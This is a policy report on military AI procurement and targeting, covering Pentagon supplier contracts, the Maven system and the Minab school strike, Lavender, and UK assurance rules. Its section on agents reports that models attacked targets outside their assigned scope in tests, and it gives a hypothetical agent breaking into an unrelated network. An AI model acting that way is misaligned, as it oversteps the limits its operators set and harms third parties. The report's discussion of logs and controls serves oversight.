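The Senate committee's bill for 2027 is more specific, with requirements for stopping autonomous weapons and recording how they select targets, but it may not become law. In April, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) described Congress as far from passing any guardrails on military AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least a few seconds to consider an AI weapon's proposed action. A tester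 could measure compliance with a stopwatch, but five seconds would do little to help an officer decide whether a building contains civilians.

### The terms suppliers accepted

On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX to use their technology on classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). SpaceX now includes xAI, which makes Grok. Anthropic, whose Claude had been the first such model on classified systems, had refused the "all lawful purposes" standard.

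OpenAI has published some of its contract's wording and described other parts in its own words. Only press reports describe the terms that Google and xAI accepted.

| | OpenAI: published contract text | OpenAI: company's description | Google: press reports | xAI: press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, with limits on surveillance and weapons | No mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | Any lawful government purpose | All lawful use |
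| What the supplier may refuse | Not in the published text | It controls its safety software and may end the contract after a breach | No veto, and it adjusts safety settings on request | Not public |
| Where the model runs | Not in the published text | In the cloud only | Classified networks | Classified networks |
| Who updates it | Not in the published text | OpenAI updates the safety software | Not public | Not public |
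| Supplier's staff | Not in the published text | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances | Not public | Not public |

The contract text in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker than the company's summary of it. OpenAI lists a "red line" against using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids using the model to direct them independently where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". Since Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each strike, this part of the clause might not restrict a drone that has passed the senior reviews.

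OpenAI also claims that the contract holds the department to today's laws and policies even if they change later. The published wording gives a date for Directive 3000.09 when citing its testing rules, but the sentence about human control has no date or phrase such as "as of signing". Other parts of the contract may include one, but under the published text alone, a new directive could change what the supplier has agreed to.

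The company's other argument is that it runs the model in the cloud, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. This is a real obstacle, because a drone that depends on a distant data centre is useless once the enemy jams its link. But a weapon with a working link could still receive a target from the cloud, and planning software doesn't need to be on the weapon.

The surveillance terms are stronger. After criticism of the first version, OpenAI and the department added text on March 2 that forbids deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. Existing law does not clearly prevent agencies from buying such data, so the new text adds a restriction. However, it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. OpenAI also says that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement, but the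 quoted text does not include that requirement.

Google kept less control. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios, citing The Information. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* reports that the parties also agreed the AI should not be used for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called this "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". The contract is classified, so outsiders cannot check his reading. Google can still decline to build something, and in February it withdrew from a $100 million contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*.

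The evidence that xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard is weaker. *Pentagon, Musk's xAI reach agreement to use Grok in classified systems* (News, 2026) repeats an Axios report that cites a defence official. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI's control over its safety software, which screens requests and answers, may not last. The military would like the software to intervene less often. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the military asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The June memorandum then ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also told them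 to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies.

If OpenAI updates a filter and the new version blocks a request during an operation, OpenAI would arguably violate the memorandum. The government could avoid this conflict by approving the filters in advance. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements, which may resolve the conflict. The approval rule would also help testers, because a supplier could no longer replace a model without telling anyone.

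### When an agent goes beyond its orders

These contracts mostly regulate what people use a model for, but an agent can do something that nobody asked for. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, reported on a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in more than a quarter of runs. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were switched off, so the result does not predict how often the product on sale would do this. But a military customer may want such safeguards relaxed.

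The same month, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its assigned scope in internal tests. The department's 30-day target starts with a model's public release, so it never applied to this one. OpenAI itself decided to hold the model back, and a less cautious supplier might have released it.

Suppose an officer tells an AI agent to check whether a port's computers have the latest security updates. The agent finds that a crane company's network is connected to the port's and breaks into it to check those computers too. The officer's order was lawful, but the break-in may not have been, and an "any lawful use" clause doesn't help anyone prevent it. Contract limits that depend on intention have the same weakness. If an agent collects files on American dock workers while carrying out another task,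 the department could say that nobody intentionally used the agent for surveillance.

The 2024 framework did not mention agents, though its minimum practices would have covered an agent whose output led to risky actions. The June memorandum comes closer to addressing them with its definition of controllability. To meet that definition, the port agent would need a log that an officer can read while the agent works, and a way to stop it before it reaches the crane company.

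A buyer could test this by giving the agent 300 varied tasks, some with a shortcut outside its assignment, and rejecting it if it took one. As with the folder summaries, a clean record would put the violation rate below about 1 percent, which may not be low enough. If the 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil each did one task a day, a 1 percent rate would mean 1,000 violations a day. So the agent's account should also be blocked from other networks, since the block works whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

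### Who decides when the law is silent

Existing law already covers many of the worst outcomes. Deliberately attacking civilians is a crime whether a person or a program picked the target. But the law contains few rules on the evidence an agency needs before it relies on a tool, such as how many tests to run or what error rate to accept. It also doesn't clearly require a warning on an intelligence report written entirely by a machine. The 2024 framework filled some of these gaps, but "any lawful use" leaves all of them open.

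The department replies that elected authority, not suppliers, should set the limits. According to Klare, Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the president to the troops, with commanders accountable at every level. This is a strong argument against a supplier's veto. Voters cannot remove a technology company's chief executive, who may also not know the classified facts behind an operation. With eight suppliers, the same mission could also be subject to eight sets of rules.

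But the argument is about who should decide, not what they should decide. A government can accept a supplier's condition, or write its own, without giving up its authority. The 2024 framework, also written by an elected president's administration, contained limits stricter than the law. The department itself accepted such a limit in March, when it agreed not to track Americans with purchased data.

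Voters also need to know what the government does in order to hold it accountable. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raised concerns in July about misuse of the tools on classified networks and about how little the department tells Congress and the public. Presidents can also rescind executive rules quickly, and the framework lasted less than 20 months before a new president rescinded it. If Congress put the warning on machine-written intelligence into a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it, and a later president would need a vote in Congress to repeal it.

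## Human review of AI-assisted targeting: the Maven Smart System

Directive 3000.09 does not cover the Maven Smart System, which US officers use to choose what to bomb, so the main safeguard is the officer who examines each proposed target. This review does little good if the officer has only seconds for it or sees only the information the software used.

### From a satellite picture to a strike

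Officers use the term "kill chain" for the six steps from finding a target to destroying it: identify a possible target, locate it, decide whether it is lawful to attack, rank it against others, assign a weapon and fire. By 2024, Maven could reportedly perform four of the six.

If a satellite photographs a missile launcher on a desert road, a classifier trained on at least 4 million labelled images draws a yellow box around the launcher on the user's map. Other software adds radar, intercepted signals and other available data on the location. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had connected 179 data sources by 2024. Blue boxes on the map mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. An analyst compares the yellow box with the picture, and if she agrees that it contains a launcher and not a lorry loaded with pipes, she can nominate the launcher as a target.

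A targeting officer opens the nomination on a screen called the Target Workbench, approves or rejects it, and puts the approved targets in order. Another function recommends which aircraft and bomb to use. After a commander chooses, Maven can send the order directly to the weapon system. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, described selecting a target as "left click, right click, left click" in a demonstration.

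Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) explains that Maven's language models let people query its data in ordinary English. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic's Claude, the model in use when the Iran war began, helped suggest and rank targets. A ranking is harder to review than a yellow box around an object in an image, because reviewers have no picture to compare the ranking with.

Several people handle a target before a strike, but each relies mostly on what the previous one passed on. The officer at the Target Workbench may see a label such as "military compound" that an analyst entered years earlier. Unless the procedure requires her to look at a recent image, she can follow it carefully and still approve the wrong building.

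### Speed, scale and a thin record on accuracy

Maven reached combat within months. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates the system's arrival in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December 2017, drawing on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Google, the original AI contractor, did not renew its contract after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter in 2018, and Palantir replaced it.

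Most published figures on Maven measure speed. In the Army's first live-fire exercise with the system, in 2020, the targeting process took 743 minutes, and it later took less than one minute. In 2024 a senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats the best-known staffing comparison, in which 20 soldiers did work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. But the 20 soldiers were on an exercise, and the comparison does not count mistakes.

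Accuracy figures are scarce and old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that human analysts in the Army corps that tested Maven correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. Newer classifiers are presumably better, but outsiders cannot check because, according to Newsmax, the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

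There is also no good public evidence on civilian harm. Shabibi describes the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor who lost an arm says that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If the survivor is right, the classifier correctly detected a vehicle, but people drew the wrong conclusion from the detection.

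Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), published in The Intercept, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This doesn't show that Maven caused the rise in deaths, because the United States also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017. Comparing the years before and after cannot separate Maven's effect from that of the looser rules. Separating them would require knowing which strikes used Maven, and the number of such strikes is classified even for Iraq and Syria.

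Maven has kept spreading despite the lack of evidence. In May 2025, when it had more than 20,000 active users, the Pentagon raised the spending limit on its contract from $480 million to $1.3 billion. By March 2026 it had about 25,000 users, and the deputy defence secretary wrote that it would become an official programme of record by the end of September.

NATO's communications agency also completed the purchase of a version, MSS NATO, on March 25, 2025, for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. NATO planned to start using it within 30 days, and by August its training centre was calling it the alliance's first AI-enabled command-and-control system for warfighting. Most NATO members, unlike the United States, have ratified Additional Protocol I, which requires anyone planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Officers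 from those countries may have to show what they checked, so they have a particular interest in the records the system keeps.

### How many minutes an officer has

The war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, and the United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post, attributes this pace partly to AI. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax. Totals for the first month differ. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* gives the administration's figure of 11,000 targets on the 32nd day, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000.

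The time available for each target is easy to calculate if the size of the staff is known:

minutes per target = (reviewers × minutes each works) / (targets × checks per target)

The department has not published how many people reviewed targets for Iran. For illustration, if each member of the 20-person team from the exercises did nothing but review targets for 12 hours a day, the team would have 14,400 minutes of review time each day.

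| Targets a day | Origin of the figure | Minutes each, one check | Minutes each, two checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Iran, after three weeks (low) | 48 | 24 |
| 500 | Iran, after three weeks (high) | 29 | 14 |
| 1,000 | Iran, first day | 14 | 7 |
| 5,000 | Reported capacity with language models | 3 | 1.4 |

The true figures could be higher or lower. Central Command surely had more than 20 people on the task, and they must have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. But a targeting team also has to find targets and match them with weapons. The officer who could decide on 80 targets an hour was spending 45 seconds on each.

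Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has made a much bolder claim. In an interview replayed by Democracy Now!, he said that planning for about 1,000 targets in the second Gulf War took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes. By his figures, a planner now works 1,300 to 2,600 times as fast as in the earlier war. These figures are a vendor's illustration, and a buyer shouldn't base staffing plans on them.

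Now add a hypothetical error rate. Suppose that 5 percent of nominations are wrong, because the object is not what the label claims or is no longer there. Of 1,000 nominations, 50 wrong ones reach the reviewers. The number that get past them is

wrong strikes = nominations × error rate × (1 − share of errors caught)

If the reviewers catch 80 percent of the first day's 50 errors, 10 wrong strikes go ahead. At the same rates, 13,000 nominations would produce 130 wrong strikes. To let through only one of the first day's errors, the reviewers would have to catch 98 percent. Automation bias makes that harder, because 19 of every 20 nominations are correct, and a reviewer who has approved 19 good targets in a row has every reason to expect another.

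More time helps only with errors that reviewers can see. Suppose 40 of the 50 wrong nominations are misread pictures, and the other 10 rest on old records that the reviewers also use. If the reviewers catch 90 percent of the misread pictures and none of the bad records, 14 errors get through. If extra time lets them catch 95 percent of the misread pictures, 12 errors still get through. A second source, such as a new photograph or a local map, would help more with the remaining errors than another ten minutes with the same file.

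Commanders may not want to spend time on careful review, which looks like a bottleneck when a headquarters measures success by targets per day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The final Iranian count was 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, which carries a Bloomberg report, gives more than 150 dead and at least 123 children. The difference in the number of children is probably three pupils whose remains searchers never found. In March, members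 of Congress wrote of at least 175 civilian deaths, which may reflect early and less reliable counts. The United States has not published its own count.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, and press reports in March described a preliminary US finding that the United States was responsible. By late November the Pentagon had not released its investigation or formally accepted responsibility. Most of what is public about the cause therefore comes from a September Bloomberg report citing unnamed officials, and from other outlets that relayed it.

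By their account, an outdated record in US databases still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but by 2016 it had its own entrances and a wall separated it from the rest of the compound. By 2017, a football pitch was visible from above. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an intelligence analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019, but the analyst's notes went into a system not connected to the main targeting database.

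In late February, the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to complete the target list. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped staff do work on target lists in minutes that had once taken hours. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that map civilian surroundings and suggest less dangerous ways to attack, and no one from those teams reviewed the Minab site.

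Officials complained that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Both statements can be true, because the software may have worked as designed while staff wrongly believed it checked for these problems. In that case the fault lay in training and procedure, and an accuracy test of Maven's classifiers would not have found it.

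A July CNN report complicates this explanation. According to CNN, military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about the site was out of date, and the users ignored the warnings. The warnings may have appeared in a different system from the one the target planners were watching. Without the investigation's report, outsiders cannot tell whether staff missed, dismissed or never received a warning, and each would need a different remedy.

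A UN fact-finding mission reached a harsher conclusion in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school was the intended point of impact and that those responsible had acted recklessly despite a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site. The White House responded by denouncing the UN Human Rights Council, to which the mission reports. If the mission is right, the use of AI does not excuse anyone, because the people who plan an attack have a duty to verify the target.

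Much about the AI's role is still unknown. No published evidence shows that Maven first proposed the school as a target, or that any model ranked it or summarised the file on it. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, has said that people make the final decisions on what to strike.

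Claude's role is also unclear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike. That is plausible for a supplier whose model runs inside another company's product on classified networks. Stanley has since credited a version of xAI's Grok, working through Maven, with helping to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, so it is uncertain which language model handled which targets. The department had by then ordered the military to stop using Claude.

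After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that reviewers may have missed. According to Zee News, these functions have already found some anomalies. They are useful, but they could worsen the original problem if staff again assume that a target without a flag has no errors. A function that compares records can find a contradiction between two databases only if it has access to both, and in 2019 the analyst's note was in a database that targeting staff did not use.

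### Lavender

Israel's military provides the best-known comparison. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. At one point it had marked about 37,000 people. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

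At that rate, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The same officers put the error rate at about 10 percent, a figure Republic World repeats. They said it came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the military allowed wider use of the lists. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700 people. The check covered only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether he was at home when the bomb fell or who was with him.

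The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. The dispute is partly about words, because a database that ranks people by their similarity to known militants does much the same job as a system that identifies militants. The factual disagreement is about how much checking took place, and a written rule requiring verification does not show how long anyone spent on it.

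Later reporting supports the general picture but does not establish how long human review of targets took, and no log of review times is public. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had weakened its safeguards for civilians early in the war and had routinely failed to review the harm after strikes. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, but said that it had acted lawfully.

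Lavender's reviewers also had a harder task than Maven's usually do. An officer using Maven can compare a yellow box with a picture, and the pitch at Minab was visible in satellite images, but a photograph doesn't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. In 20 seconds, an officer reviewing a Lavender target could check that the target was male. To check his membership, she would have needed the messages and contacts behind his rating, and time to read them.

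### Controls that leave a record

The arguments over Minab and Lavender have persisted partly because outsiders have only testimony from anonymous sources and denials from institutions with a stake in the outcome. A few controls would have produced better evidence, and some might have prevented mistakes.

A log is the easiest safeguard to add. For each target, it would record the date of the newest image anyone opened, the date a person last confirmed what the building was, the model versions involved, any warnings, the name of the approving officer and how long the file was open. An inspector could then find out within an hour how many of the first day's 1,000 targets rested on a classification more than five years old. If the software also refused to submit a fixed target without a recent image, somebody would at least have had one of the school on screen. The unit that ordered the strikes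 should not be able to edit the log, because it could then alter the records after a strike went wrong.

A time floor sets a minimum review time for each target. With a ten-minute floor, the hypothetical team of 20 could approve at most 1,440 targets a day, or 720 if two people had to check each one separately. Under the two-person rule, a commander who wanted 1,000 strikes would need 28 reviewers. The floor would need an exception for urgent cases, such as a launcher about to fire, but a school on a fixed site would not qualify. The log would record how often officers used the exception.

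Reviewers could still meet the minimum review time by leaving a file open without reading it. Supervisors can measure attention by planting target nominations they know to be wrong and removing them before any order reaches a weapon. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is about 80 percent, give or take 11 percentage points. Some of the planted errors should be outdated records with nothing odd in the file, because a quick look will miss them.

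Damage assessment means examining what a strike hit. Maven's AI tools can reportedly evaluate strikes as well as help plan them, but using them for both is circular. If the database lists a school as a barracks, an assessment based on the same database will record a destroyed barracks. An independent team would use new imagery, local news and outside casualty reports, and would check a random sample of strikes as well as those that draw complaints. Checking one strike in 50 would have meant 260 cases in the first month, if O'Connor's total is right. It would also have given the department an error rate for Maven-assisted strikes, a figure it has never published.

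Such a team needs staff and a deadline. An inspector general found that the military no longer had the people or tools to comply with two laws on civilian casualties. The House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completion, according to The Straits Times. Officials said in October that the report had been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still under way. The 30 days do not start while the Pentagon maintains this, so a deadline that ran from the date of the strike would be harder to evade.

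The last control is the authority to suspend the tool, which should belong to a named officer who is not accountable for the number of targets struck. Some Pentagon personnel reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. No public evidence shows that anyone then paused Maven, and stopping the whole system during the war might have endangered troops who relied on its map. But an officer could have suspended its use only for fixed sites whose classification nobody had confirmed for several years, until analysts had checked a current image of each. Moving launchers and other urgent targets would have remained available, and the order and its date would have been logged.

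## Buying AI from outside suppliers: the British system card

After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faulty intelligence. A buyer can raise such gaps before signing a contract by having the supplier write down what the product checks and what it leaves to the user. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) proposed a standard form for this information, which they call a system card. They did the work at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI.

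### What was wrong with suppliers' evidence

Between June and September 2023, Powell and Oswald reviewed the literature, interviewed 28 people from government, industry and universities, and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. They illustrated the card with three hypothetical purchases but did not test it on a real one. The study is therefore good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but not of whether the card improves decisions.

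Many suppliers already provide a model card, a short file on a model's purpose, training data, test results and known limits. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, has a system called Bailo that stores these cards and puts each one through a technical review and a policy review. Powell and Oswald found that a model card usually has no separate places for claims and evidence, so a developer can enter an opinion where a buyer expects a test result. Suppliers also tend to promote the product rather than set out its limits. Some use software that fills in the card automatically, and then nobody considers what else the buyer should know. A model card also covers a single model, whereas a product may chain several together and add filters.

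OpenAI and other developers publish longer system cards that cover a whole product. Powell and Oswald thought these had too little structure, so a reader can find the evidence convincing without noticing what is missing. They also considered a method from safety engineering in which the supplier breaks a broad claim, such as "this tool is fair", into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. This puts more pressure on suppliers, but the resulting documents are hard to write, read and compare. The British card is a compromise, with fixed headings and a column for evidence beside every question.

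An agency would also give suppliers a list of approved ways to produce that evidence, such as particular impact assessments or simulated attacks. Without the list, a supplier could choose whichever test its product did best on. Powell and Oswald left compiling the list for later work.

### The six parts

The summary is for senior officials with little time. It gives the product's name and version and explains how much of the organisation's work would suffer if the product failed. It also names the people who fill in the card and those who assess it, and these must be separate roles.

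The agency writes the part on mission and legal compliance without the supplier. This part describes who will use the tool and for what, which uses the agency prohibits, and why a method without AI would not be enough. It also states the legal basis, including any warrants under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which governs interception.

For the supply chain, the card lists the organisation responsible for each stage of development and a contact there, ideally someone with security clearance. It also covers where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from, much as an AI bill of materials would. The agency can add reports from site visits and an assessment of whether the supplier's other customers raise security concerns.

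The performance and security section requires results for the agency's own task, broken down by the conditions likely to affect them, and a reason for choosing each measure. It also asks for evidence of testing against deliberate attack and a list of remaining weaknesses. One official told Powell and Oswald that most companies were probably good at other testing but might be missing security.

The system card's ethics section uses GCHQ's headings of fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, and privacy. It is the weakest section, because national security bodies had not agreed on common principles and a reviewer would struggle to say what counts as failing.

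The last part covers user training, monitoring, error reports and the dates of future updates and reviews. The agency would revise the card whenever the supplier updated or retrained the system.

### A card for an invented product

Suppose Defence Intelligence, part of the Ministry of Defence (MOD), wants a tool that reads intercepted documents and flags those an analyst should read first. The table gives an evasive answer and a good one for each part of the card.

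| Part | Evasive answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "A platform that transforms intelligence work" | Version 3.2 sorts documents into "read first" and "read later". If it fails, analysts go back to sorting by date. |
| Mission and law | "Complies with all applicable laws" | Twelve analysts use it on documents intercepted under the listed warrants. Nobody may delete a document because of its ranking. |
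| Supply chain | "Trained on high-quality proprietary data" | A named firm supplied the base model, and another labelled 40,000 documents for further training. The origin of the base model's own data is unknown. |
| Performance and security | "97.6 percent accurate" | In a test on 5,000 documents, it found 180 of the 200 that mattered (95 percent of the typed ones and 70 percent of the handwritten ones). Hidden instructions changed the ranking of 6 documents out of 100. |
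| Ethics | "Committed to responsible AI" | It wrongly flags 12 percent of harmless documents in one dialect and 5 percent of the rest. Analysts know this and check for it. |
| Updates | "Continuously improved" | The supplier changes nothing without consent. The agency repeats the test before each update and reviews the card every six months. |

The 97.6 percent figure could be true of the same tool. The supplier can set a strict threshold, so the tool flags only the documents it scores highest, or a loose one, so it flags more.

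| Setting | Documents flagged | Important ones found (of 200) | Share of flagged documents that matter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 200 | 140 | 70% | 97.6% |
| Loose | 450 | 180 | 40% | 94.2% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | none flagged | 96.0% |

Accuracy is the share of all 5,000 documents that the tool sorts correctly. Because 4,800 of them don't matter, a tool that flagged nothing would be 96 percent accurate. The loose setting has the lowest accuracy but misses only 20 important documents, while the strict one misses 60. This is why Powell and Oswald ask for results at several thresholds, including recall (the share of important documents the tool finds) and precision (the share of flagged documents that matter). The agency can then decide whether finding 40 more important documents is worth the time to read 250 more flagged ones.

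In the good supply-chain answer, the supplier admits that it doesn't know something. A reviewer can then weigh that risk or ask the base model's developer for the missing information. But an honest supplier could lose the contract to an evasive one unless the agency treats a vague answer as no answer.

### Responsibility, risk and safety evidence in JSP 936

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, sets compulsory rules for the AI that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) develops, buys or uses. Unlike the 2024 US framework, it has no list of banned uses. The ministry believes almost any idea for a system could be acceptable with the right human control, so it judges how a system works rather than what it does.

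Each major branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the branch has suitable procedures and that somebody is accountable for each risk. Every year the branch's executive board must send the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, a statement of AI ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence. Project teams rate the ethical risk of each use by its likelihood and impact, and the rating determines who must approve the use.

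| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The branch, which may delegate the decision |

Teams rate the risk that would remain if their safeguards worked as intended. For the document tool, a team might promise that analysts will eventually read the whole "read later" pile, so that a missed warning is only delayed. The risk might then be moderate, but it could be major if nobody ever reads the pile and the warning is lost. Since a team can get approval more easily by promising staff, whoever approves the rating should check that the team has the analysts.

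JSP 936 requires a hazard analysis and evidence of how the tool performs across its intended operating conditions, including unusual cases. The tool must also behave safely when inputs fall outside those conditions. Developers must keep training, test and verification data apart, and an independent team uses the verification data to check the model. If the AI replaces a person, the ministry may accept evidence that the risk is no greater than before. JSP 936 recognises that it may be impossible to explain an individual decision and relies on testing instead. This approach works better for sorting documents than for rating rare attacks.

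A product bought from an outside supplier must inspire as much confidence as one the ministry builds itself. Teams must require suppliers to show that they are competent, and must ensure that the origin of all training and test data is documented. But the ministry uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and it says only that contracts "should consider" access to data and algorithms. A team could therefore sign a contract that gives it no way to document the data as required.

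The rules also call for evidence "commensurate" with the risk without setting pass marks. Civilian rules have the same gap. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a review of 37 British and EU documents on AI assurance, found that the documents leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies.

### How far Britain has applied them

When the ministry published JSP 936, it called the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were unfinished. MOD's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) reports that 17 organisations, including the Army and the Oil and Pipeline Agency, had appointed responsible officers. More than half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Even so, the ministry judged its work on responsible AI to be at a "formative stage", and in their statements all the officers named a shortage of qualified staff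 as the greatest challenge.

The same report describes a pressing need for more consistent contract terms and warns that organisations may duplicate one another's work. Organisations can use supplier questionnaires and model cards in procurement, but the report does not require them to. It does not give the number of systems that officials approved, refused or withdrew, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ministry's procedure has ever stopped a system.

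A review of JSP 936 was due by November 2026, but the ministry does not appear to have published a new version. *AI in defence*, an article by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions events of March 2026 and still describes JSP 936 as the main framework. The ministry's Defence AI Centre has added a practitioner's handbook, which another law firm, Burges Salmon, considers an important indication of the evidence the ministry expects. The second part of JSP 936, which contains a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not public, according to AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion aid for project teams. A new supplier may therefore have to ask a contact in the ministry how officials will assess its product.

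The CETaS card has no official status, and no intelligence agency appears to have said publicly that it uses the card. CETaS and Imperial College London have since studied the assurance market. According to techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security*, their study found that several factors limit both supply and demand.

### Trade secrets

A supplier may refuse to describe its training data because competitors could copy its methods, or because the data might expose it to copyright claims. One official told Powell and Oswald that the origin of data was the "biggest issue" with AI from outside suppliers.

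Independent testing can replace some of this disclosure. The agency can measure how well the document tool performs on the agency's own material without seeing any training data, provided it tests with intercepts that the supplier has never had. But no performance test can establish whether the training data was collected lawfully, and tests for deliberate tampering have limits. For those questions, someone has to examine the data or its records.

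That person need not work for the agency. Powell and Oswald suggest a contractual right to audits, with a trusted third party holding the supplier's secrets in escrow for approved examiners. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) discusses a similar arrangement, in which the supplier divides its safety case into modules and hides the inner part of its own module. Someone both sides trust must still read the hidden part. If a supplier refuses even that, an agency would be right to reject a tool for handling intercepted documents, but it might accept one that books meeting rooms.

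Contract penalties are a weaker remedy. A supplier could guarantee that none of its data came from unlawful sources and agree to pay if that proved false. But the agency can claim the money only if it discovers the breach, and payment can't undo the harm if analysts never read a warning. Powell and Oswald note that suppliers often have significant bargaining power, so a customer with no alternative may not enforce the penalty. Penalties suit failures that the agency can easily detect, such as an unannounced change of model. The agency could also withhold the first payment until the card is complete.

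### Buyers who cannot check the answers

A detailed card is of little use to an organisation where nobody is qualified to read it. Powell and Oswald warn that assurance can become rubber-stamping and create a false sense of security. Minutes from the MOD (2024) record a reminder to its ethics advisers that "Responsible AI is not free".

NOVA (2026), a supplier's compliance pack for an AI product of the same name, rates the product's overall risk as moderate, the level at which a single branch can approve it. But under JSP 936 each use of a system gets its own rating, and a supplier cannot know every use. Buyers should rate the product based on how they plan to use it, though an understaffed buyer may be tempted to copy the supplier's rating.

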